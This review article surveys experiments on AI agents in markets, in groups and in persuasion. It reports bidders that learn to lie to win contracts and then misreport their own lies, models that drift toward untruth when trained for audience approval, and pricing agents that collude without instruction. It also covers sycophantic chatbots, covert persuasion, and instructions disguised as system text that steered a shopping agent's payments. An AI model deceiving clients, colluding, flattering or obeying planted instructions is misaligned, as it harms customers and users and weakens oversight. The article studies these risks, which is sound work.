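In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six language models played bidders competing for a client's work in 50 scenarios. Each scenario had two bidders with private profiles. For example, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior architect could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. Another model, GPT-4o, played the client and chose a winner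 from the bidders' statements alone. GPT-4o also audited each statement against the bidder's private profile and counted the falsehoods. Human experts who checked 50 sessions agreed with 96% of the client's choices.

After a session of five rounds, one of the bidders reviewed what had happened, including its opponent's moves, and rewrote its own instructions once. Its weights did not change. The table gives the results for bidders whose original instructions did not mention lying.

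| Model | Turns containing a falsehood, before and after | Contracts won, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% → 78% | 6% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% → 70% | 4% → 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52% → 68% | 8% → 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 44% → 56% | 2% → 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40% → 60% | 4% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 36% → 48% | 10% → 40% |

After revising its strategy, every model lied more and won more often. Before the revision, these bidders had already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions.

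It is also unclear how many of the extra wins came from lying. In tests without any revision, giving bidders explicit permission to misrepresent themselves made them lie more but did not help them win. Against Qwen, for example, Kimi won 80% of contracts when its instructions did not mention lying and 66% when they allowed it. A bidder that revised its strategy had also seen the client's feedback and faced an opponent that had revised nothing, so it may have learned to write better proposals. The starting win rates are also odd, because neither bidder's reported rate in the single-round contests was above 12%, even though the client had to choose one of the two.

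Ying and colleagues then used Gemini, Qwen and Kimi in 10 of the scenarios to compare three ways of having bidders revise their strategies. Some bidders got no guidance, others were told to win at all costs, and a third group was told not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. All three groups also had permission to misrepresent themselves, so the third group had conflicting instructions.

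Honesty guidance worked only partly. It reduced the share of turns containing a falsehood to about 40%, compared with 82% for Gemini and Qwen without guidance, and Gemini still won every contract. However, Gemini and Kimi made more false claims in each of those turns, so their totals rose from fewer than four per session to more than five. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that honesty needs more elaborate persuasion, but the claims they counted were false, so these bidders weren't winning honestly.

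Deceptive strategies also worked better than honest ones in new situations. Bidders revised their strategy in one scenario and then used it in nine others. Before any revision, they won 11% to 22% of the contracts in those nine scenarios. With deception guidance, Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while Qwen with honesty guidance won 67%. This is probably because a false promise to meet the deadline appeals to any client who can't check it, whereas an honest proposal has to be based on what the bidder can really offer.

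This advantage depends on not getting caught, as in Harris's model of self-designing AI systems. The client in the experiment never receives a late website, writes a bad review or refuses to rehire the bidder.

The agents' answers about whether they had lied also became less reliable. Bidders that revised their strategy without guidance, or with honesty guidance, correctly labelled all their deceptive statements when asked to assess them. After deception guidance, Gemini identified 67% of its deceptive statements and Qwen 70%. In one self-assessment, Kimi described misleading claims as "bluffing" and a normal part of bargaining.

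### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Training can make such changes more permanent, because it alters the model itself and not just its instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product descriptions, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version with more votes. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, and models trained this way usually won more contests.

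The table shows results for this second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, judged the messages untruthful.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Untruthful before | Untruthful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
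| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information did not mention the material. Another model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news report gave at least 78. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and the training did not reward lying itself.

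The paper's most striking figure is a 189% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts attracted more attention and became more truthful, so competition for an audience doesn't always reward falsehood. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change.

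The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. Human raters preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the rate in simulation. But this test does not show that untrue claims in the descriptions caused the preference.

A company that trained a sales model this way might never notice the problem, because its sales would rise and nearly all its advertisements would still be accurate. But at Llama's rate of misrepresentation, a firm that published a million product descriptions would mislead customers in about 3,000 more of them than before the training. When El and Zou tried to use OpenAI's own service to train one of its models on election material, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

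### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Agents can also harm customers without telling them anything false. One way is collusion, where supposed competitors cooperate at the expense of others, even without an agreement. Suppose two shops each earn $50 a week by charging a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and earns $80 that week. But if the other then cuts its price too, both earn only $20 a week until the price war ends. The first shop gains $30 once and then loses $30 each week of the war, so it ends up worse off if the war lasts two weeks or more. Two pricing agents that expect this response can keep prices high without exchanging a message. Competition law may not cover this, because it targets agreements between people.

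*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that language-model pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. The agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation, and small changes in their instructions changed prices substantially.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because an agent that never tries a lower price will also charge too much. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how each agent would respond if the other cut its price. Earlier studies mostly inferred this response from agents' written reasoning or from how their prices followed a rival's, but two agents' prices can also move together because one copies the other.

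Other experiments use a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Lin and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models run two firms that sold the same two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50. The firms could see past prices and quantities but could not communicate. In all 10 runs, each firm took over the product it could make more cheaply, often producing about 80 units of it while its rival produced about 5.

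This looks like two companies dividing up a market, but prices are lower than they would be under ordinary competition between two firms, and each firm's profit is about the same. The price of each product is $100 minus half the total number of units, so an 80–5 split gives a price of $57.50. Under ordinary competition, with each firm choosing its most profitable output given the other's, they would make about 47 and 27 units, and the price would be about $63. A monopolist would charge $70. The danger is that a firm with a product to itself could later cut output and raise the price, if its rival stayed out.

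Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reported similar coordination among language models in auctions, but sellers can do well in an auction without colluding. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave the same four buyers and four sellers five different sets of trading rules. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers and either side can accept, sellers received more of the gains from trade than buyers did, although the experiment involved no known collusion. Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers posted fixed prices and buyers chose among them, but only 14% when buyers posted the prices. A researcher who tested only one set of rules could easily mistake the effects of those rules for the agents' intentions.

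### Written rules and enforced penalties

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. In a pricing experiment, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that one such instruction lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to the cost of production and below what ordinary self-interested competitors would charge.

A test in the Cournot market had a very different result. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) had argued that agents that behave well on their own can still collude when they interact, so groups of agents need outside monitoring and penalties. A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested this argument with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs. The experiment ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions.

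In the first condition, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored production figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profits for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms that spread their production again could earn relief from fines.

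| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion only | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect overall. By average collusion score, paired Grok-4 Fast agents colluded less under the ban, but paired GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. As in Thompson's account of theft, they were meant to make the expected penalty at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. The threat alone was not always enough, and the program issued at least one warning or fine in 81 of the 90 runs.

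These results depend heavily on how Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion. They scored how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, and the program penalised firms for much the same things. On their scale, the 80–5 split counts as severe even though it lowers the price. The test shows that penalties stopped firms from dividing the market, but not that customers paid less. Firms might also learn to keep prices high in ways the program does not monitor. Each round, firms facing penalties also received a notice of their status and advice on how to recover it, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions.

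Written rules may have had different effects in the two experiments because they were easier to follow in one of them. An agent told not to collude on prices can comply by lowering its price. In the Cournot market, an agent might not realize that making more of the product that costs it less is a way of dividing the market, because it also looks like a sensible business decision. A written rule also helps only if someone gives it to the agent, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to do so.

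Differences between competitors do not reliably prevent collusion either. In the pricing experiment, two agents that both valued future profits kept prices high. Making the agents less alike reduced this tendency, but a difference in model size alone had little effect. In the Cournot market, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Penalties would be harder to apply outside an experiment. The monitoring program received accurate figures for every firm, and no firm could hide its sales, lobby for weaker rules or influence the program. A real regulator would lack these advantages, and it might be getting help from agents like the ones it was regulating.

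### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in a market the company held at a San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade. An agent with a $100 budget then negotiated for them without consulting them again. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

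Everyone in that market had the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. To see whether a better agent made a difference, Anthropic also ran two simulated markets in which each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

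Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, though, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices, so people with the weaker model could not make up for it that way.

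This matters for the proposal to give everyone a loyal AI representative, because Haiku was no less loyal than Opus but got worse deals. If companies can afford better agents than their customers, customers might lose a little on every purchase and see no reason to complain. Losses might be larger in a commercial market, since the volunteers were trading with colleagues and had little reason to exploit one another.

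Sellers can also gain an advantage by responding first, without negotiating better. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, built an artificial market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. Customers wanted particular dishes or building services at the lowest price. When customers' agents could choose among the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave that offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. Businesses could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving their prices.

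When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Some businesses also used invented awards, false reviews or text disguised as system instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but the disguised instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. Better models may therefore protect their users from manipulation, though even the strongest models preferred first offers. These customers lost money because their agents made mistakes, not because the agents had goals of their own, but a misaligned seller could profit from the same mistakes.

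### Agents that could not keep their earnings

None of these agents could get rich, because the employees kept the goods and the money in Project Deal, and the money in the other markets was imaginary. One Project Deal participant did tell Claude to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in the office on its behalf.

A misaligned agent in the scenario would need to reinvest what it won. It might spend its profits on computing power to run more copies of itself and win more business. No agent in these experiments could do that, and no firm went bankrupt or expanded after succeeding. The experiments therefore do not test whether a small advantage grows into a large share of resources, as the models of selection describe. They were also short, with bidders revising their strategies after five rounds and Lin and colleagues' Cournot market lasting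 50.

The experimenters also chose the agents' goals. They told the bidders to win contracts and the Cournot firms to make profits, and El and Zou trained their models to please an audience. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the bad-incentives version of the scenario, in which agents do harm while pursuing the goals their owners give them, than for the version in which agents secretly seek power.

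Larger and longer experiments could turn out better or worse for people. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a real society of agents would need individual goals, shared rules, freedom to act, and many members that interact over a long time. Most existing market experiments are too small and constrained to qualify. With more time, cheated customers could warn others and courts could punish fraud, but successful agents could also spend their profits on avoiding these warnings and penalties. An experiment could test which happens faster only if it let agents keep what they earn, pay for their own computing and deal with the same customers again.

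## Experiments on norms among AI agents and people

The bidders and pricing agents in these markets followed rules that an experimenter had written, but many social norms develop without anyone designing them. People shake hands when they meet, for example, because others expect it. Groups of AI agents that develop norms this way might behave in ways no developer intended, and people who work with them might adopt the same habits. Experiments on the first possibility use groups of language models, and evidence on the second comes from studies of how people speak, write and judge.

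### How a convention forms without a ruler

Researchers use the naming game to study how norms form. In each round, a random pair of agents from a group each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember only their own recent rounds, and there is no reward for agreement across the whole group.

Agreement spreads anyway. Suppose that 6 of 24 agents happen to favour Q and 4 favour M. An agent that says Q is more likely to match its partner than one that says M, and after a match it says Q again. Agents that fail to match tend to switch to the name their partner used. Q therefore gains users, which makes matches on Q even more likely, until everyone says Q.

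*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested this game with groups of 24 language-model agents, which chose from ten letters and remembered their last five turns. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The instructions did not mention a group. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 had all settled on a shared letter by the 15th round, when each agent had taken at most a few dozen turns. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed at a similar speed.

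### A bias that no single agent shows

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups predictably settled on A, because nearly every agent picked A on its first turn. But groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. When offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, no different from chance. By their third turn they chose M about 56% of the time, and the group then tended to settle on M.

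The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. After two failed matches, agents that had said M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had said Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested agents with no history one at a time would have missed this bias, because it appears only after agents have interacted with others.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". To study very large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. Playing in groups strengthened some preferences and reversed others. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups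 of six or more favoured "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were also more predictable. Small groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs, and large enough groups did so every time. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company could therefore test one agent, find it neutral, and deploy thousands of copies that all drift toward the same choice. But the choice of a word in a game matters little, and agents may stick to their training more firmly when a choice has consequences.

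### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed on a name, it usually keeps that convention indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues tested how easily a committed minority could change it by adding agents that used the rival name on every turn, regardless of what others did. The critical mass, the smallest committed share of a group that converts the rest, was about 25% in experiments with people. Among language models it ranged from 2%, or roughly one agent in a group of 48, to 67%. Names that groups already tended to choose were harder to displace. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favored name without any committed agents.

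These figures depend partly on the experiments' time limit. For most models, a minority counted as successful only if it converted the group within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

In those games, any agent could meet any other. Most real agents deal mostly with a few regular partners, but some, such as an agent that handles payments for many firms, deal with many. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks of this kind, using the probabilities that Flint and colleagues recorded. The table gives the median critical mass.

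| Where the committed agents sit | Very uneven network | Fairly even network |
|---|---|---|
| At the best-connected points | 3% | 6% |
| At random | 16% | 13% |
| At the least-connected points | 35% | 15% |

On the uneven network, about 260 well-placed agents could do what took 1,600 placed at random. The attack only requires agents that persistently hold one position and talk to many others, not hacking or false information. An agent provider with many customers could have the same effect unintentionally.

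The networks also changed how robust a convention was overall. For GPT-4o and Phi, groups where everyone could meet were the hardest to convert, so tests on such groups would make real groups look safer than they are. Llama's preferred conventions showed the opposite pattern. In seven cases the convention changed only when every agent was committed to the rival word. A regulator could not infer one model's critical mass from another's.

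### Whether the models were following a textbook

Language models are trained on the scientific literature about coordination games, so they might be copying its results when they play. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* by showing 14 models the game's instructions and asking what the instructions resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer, but still many, predicted that play would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the groups' agreement might only reflect training data. They also objected that the simulation made agreement nearly automatic by having agents keep the most recent name that had matched.

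Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this rule is a standard part of the game, and that the models had recognised a different game, since every model, when asked, thought it was playing against one opponent. Two players can safely stick with their first match, but in a group this advice would prevent agreement, because different pairs match on different names. A model that knew the textbook strategy also would not abandon a successful convention when a minority did, or develop a bias towards M that no textbook mentions.

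The reply is convincing about bias and committed minorities but less so about agreement itself, since a model can reproduce the habits of human players without recalling any particular study. The origin of the behaviour matters less for the scenario of competing agents, because deployed agents are trained on similar text and may form conventions for the same reason.

### Opinions that stay changed

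The naming game rewards agents for matching each other. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose instructions offered no reward and no reason to agree. In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's opinions and stated which of two opinions it supported. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs.

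A single formula fitted almost all the results. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from 1 if everyone supports A to −1 if everyone supports B. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P(A) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning, with a positive h favouring A. A group can stay stuck on the side its members do not favour if β is above 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is below

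√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. The table applies the formula to one leaning below the limit and one above it.

| | Mild leaning to A (h = 0.1) | Strong leaning to A (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A when the group is evenly split | 60% | 83% |
| Chance of choosing A when 95% support B | 4% | 12% |
| Where a group that starts at 95% for B ends up | Still about 96% for B | Almost entirely for A |

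More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. For pairs below the limit, temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that had favoured gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. The group switched to favouring classification by biological sex and kept that view after the stubborn agents left, although no agent remembered them. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change.

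De Marzo and colleagues call the groups that changed sides misaligned, which is too strong for many of these questions. People disagree about them, so a group that changes sides has departed from its model's usual answer but not necessarily from human values. The agents also had no evidence except one another's opinions. The result is more worrying for questions with a right answer, such as whether a bank transfer is fraudulent.

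### Forecasting an attack and recovering from it

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a question closer to that kind. Twelve copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to dismiss a computer security alert or pass it to a person. Under the instructions, agents again earned rewards for matching a partner's choice. After 15 ordinary rounds, attackers that always chose to dismiss replaced some of the agents.

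Magistrali and Shani wanted to predict the damage before the attack. From the ordinary rounds, they measured how often an agent dismissed the alert after seeing anywhere from none to five dismissals in its last five meetings. If honest agents dismiss at rate m and k of the N agents are attackers, an agent sees dismissals at a rate of about

[(N − k)m + k]/N.

With four attackers among 12 agents and honest agents dismissing 65% of the time, each agent sees dismissals about 77% of the time. Seeing more dismissals makes an agent dismiss more often, which influences the others. The forecast is the dismissal rate at which this process settles.

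| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The errors were under one percentage point, although a constant guess of 65% would also have met the study's five-point standard for success. The method's predictions were also within five points for groups of up to 48. Testing one agent alone was less accurate and overestimated the attack-free dismissal rate by 18 points.

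When Magistrali and Shani replaced the attackers with new honest agents, average behaviour returned close to its original level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30. Removing the attackers without replacing them was less reliable, as all four groups treated this way left the captured state but later fell back into it. A group was considered captured if at least three-quarters of its honest agents favoured dismissal for three rounds in a row.

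Letting agents read one another's reasons had mixed effects. With one alert and three attackers, the attack raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but did not raise them when the reasons were visible. With a slightly different alert and six attackers, visible reasons again reduced the attackers' influence, but they also made agents more willing to dismiss the alert even when there was no attack. Groups that saw reasons reached the captured state an average of 39 rounds sooner than groups that saw random words instead.

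The recovery here is consistent with the lasting change in the opinion experiment. In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, a group recovers if its members' own leaning is strong enough relative to their conformity. Llama 3.1 8B also returned to its usual answer on the gender question, while Gemma stayed changed. An operator would need to measure both leaning and conformity in its own agents before relying on them to recover.

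### Cooperation over generations

A norm can also require agents to give something up. In the donor game, one agent can give resources to another, which gains more than the giver loses. The two may never meet again, so the giver benefits only if other agents hear of its generosity and reward it. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether models would develop such a norm. In each group, 12 agents running the same model each wrote a one-sentence strategy and played 12 rounds. The higher-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. This continued for ten generations.

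Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, while groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher. Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

This is a small-scale example of selection, and it shows that competition does not always eliminate generosity, at least when reputations are visible. But every agent in a group started from the same model, so the experiment does not test whether generous Claude agents would survive in a market with less generous rivals.

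Punishment can also protect bad norms. In an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents could punish cheats and anyone who didn't punish them. When the instructions made agents bold and vengeful, almost everyone in two of ten groups ended up cheating, and members of those groups punished agents who tried to stop it.

### Who decides what is at stake

In all these games except the opinion experiment, the experimenters told agents what to want. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that this limits what the games can show. A norm needs a stake, something an agent acts as if it cares about, because otherwise no reward or punishment could affect its behaviour. If the instructions say that a match is worth 100 points, agents agree largely because of the points. The experiments therefore show that models can keep a norm when someone gives them a reason, but not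 which norms they would bring to a situation without such instructions.

Laboratory games with people also specify rewards, but psychologists know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. A firm might tell its purchasing agent only to get a good deal, but the agent's training may also incline it to help the supplier's agent, and no score determines which aim matters more. The customs that thousands of such agents develop will depend on inclinations that nobody specified.

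Anagnou and Salge suggest three tests for a norm. Behaviour in the group should become more similar, that similarity should disappear if agents can no longer reward or punish one another, and repeated runs from similar starts should sometimes end differently. The second test allows for norms that people have internalised and keep without enforcement. Small groups in the naming game pass, but the very large groups in Flint and colleagues' simulations fail the third test because they always end at the same word. Their shared behaviour comes from the model rather than the group's history, which puts the responsibility more clearly on the model's developer.

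Anagnou and Salge cite a study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five of six models followed their peers more when the vote was public or would affect a performance review, as people often do. This suggests that social pressure could influence agents even if nobody assigns points. They also cite a study by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models preferred descriptions written by language models more often than human raters did. If firms use agents to select suppliers or staff, people might have to write like a model to be chosen.

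### From agents to people

Such pressure is one way agents' habits could become human norms. Another is imitation, which is part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that AI could come to shape culture.

The clearest evidence of imitation concerns vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some words that are common in its output, such as "delve" and "meticulous", up to about 50% more often than before. These words are rare, so even this rise changes very little of what people say. Some speakers may also have read from scripts written with a model's help.

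Writing assistants can affect content as well as style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural topics, some with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set to favour one side. Those participants wrote more in favour of that side, and their answers to a survey straight afterwards also moved that way. The experiment does not show that the change lasted.

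The closest evidence on what people find acceptable concerns flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those with a less agreeable one. They also trusted the chatbot more. An effect of this size after one conversation could matter if millions of people ask chatbots about their quarrels. But it could fade, or friends could correct it, and the experiment measured people's intentions, not their behaviour.

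AI companions might have stronger effects on people's moral views because people return to them for months. However, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, measured loneliness and dependence, not moral views. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more.

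In all these studies, the influence came from a model's training or an experimenter's instructions. None tested whether people would adopt a convention that agents had formed among themselves. The experiments on groups of agents did not include people, though Ashery and colleagues named mixed groups as a next step. The claim that norms formed among agents will spread to human society therefore combines two separate findings. A direct test could put people into a naming game with agents that had already agreed on a word, then see whether the people kept using it with one another after the agents left.

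## Experiments on persuasion, elections and authority

AI agents could gain political influence by changing what people want from their governments, or by holding authority themselves. Researchers have tested the first in experiments where people talk to chatbots, and the second in games where agents elect, obey or exploit one another.

### Persuasion in open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned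 bonuses for doing well.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The shifts are relative to people who chatted about something non-political. Coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier chats, but the coaching did not clearly make them more persuasive.

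The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per chat, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up, so accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the AI.

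The AI was also better at getting people to give money. After a chat, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the chat.

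### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Few people outside an experiment would spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four normal weeks, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other users kept the normal chatbot for those eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income.

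Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open chat. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 with the open chat. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that hidden persuasion may have had no effect on that question.

The hidden version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's service. Even then, 40% of the targeted users never saw a mention. This only partly explains the small effect, because even among users who received the intended arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open chat's. A passing remark is probably a weak way to persuade anyone. The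 sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

The timing of the surveys also made the open chat look more effective by comparison. Velez and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after it, whereas many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old when people were surveyed. If the open chat's effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in the UK experiments, it would fall to about 0.05 standard deviations, not far above the hidden effect. An agent that talks to people every day could keep renewing its influence, although weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no sign of a growing effect.

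An agent that hides its aim could try to make up for its smaller effect on each person by raising the subject more often, but people would then be more likely to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and the episode quickly became news. Even the restrained chatbot in the experiment struck its users as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Auditors could also catch such an agent by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. An agent that argues openly has a much larger effect on each person, but it has to get people to listen.

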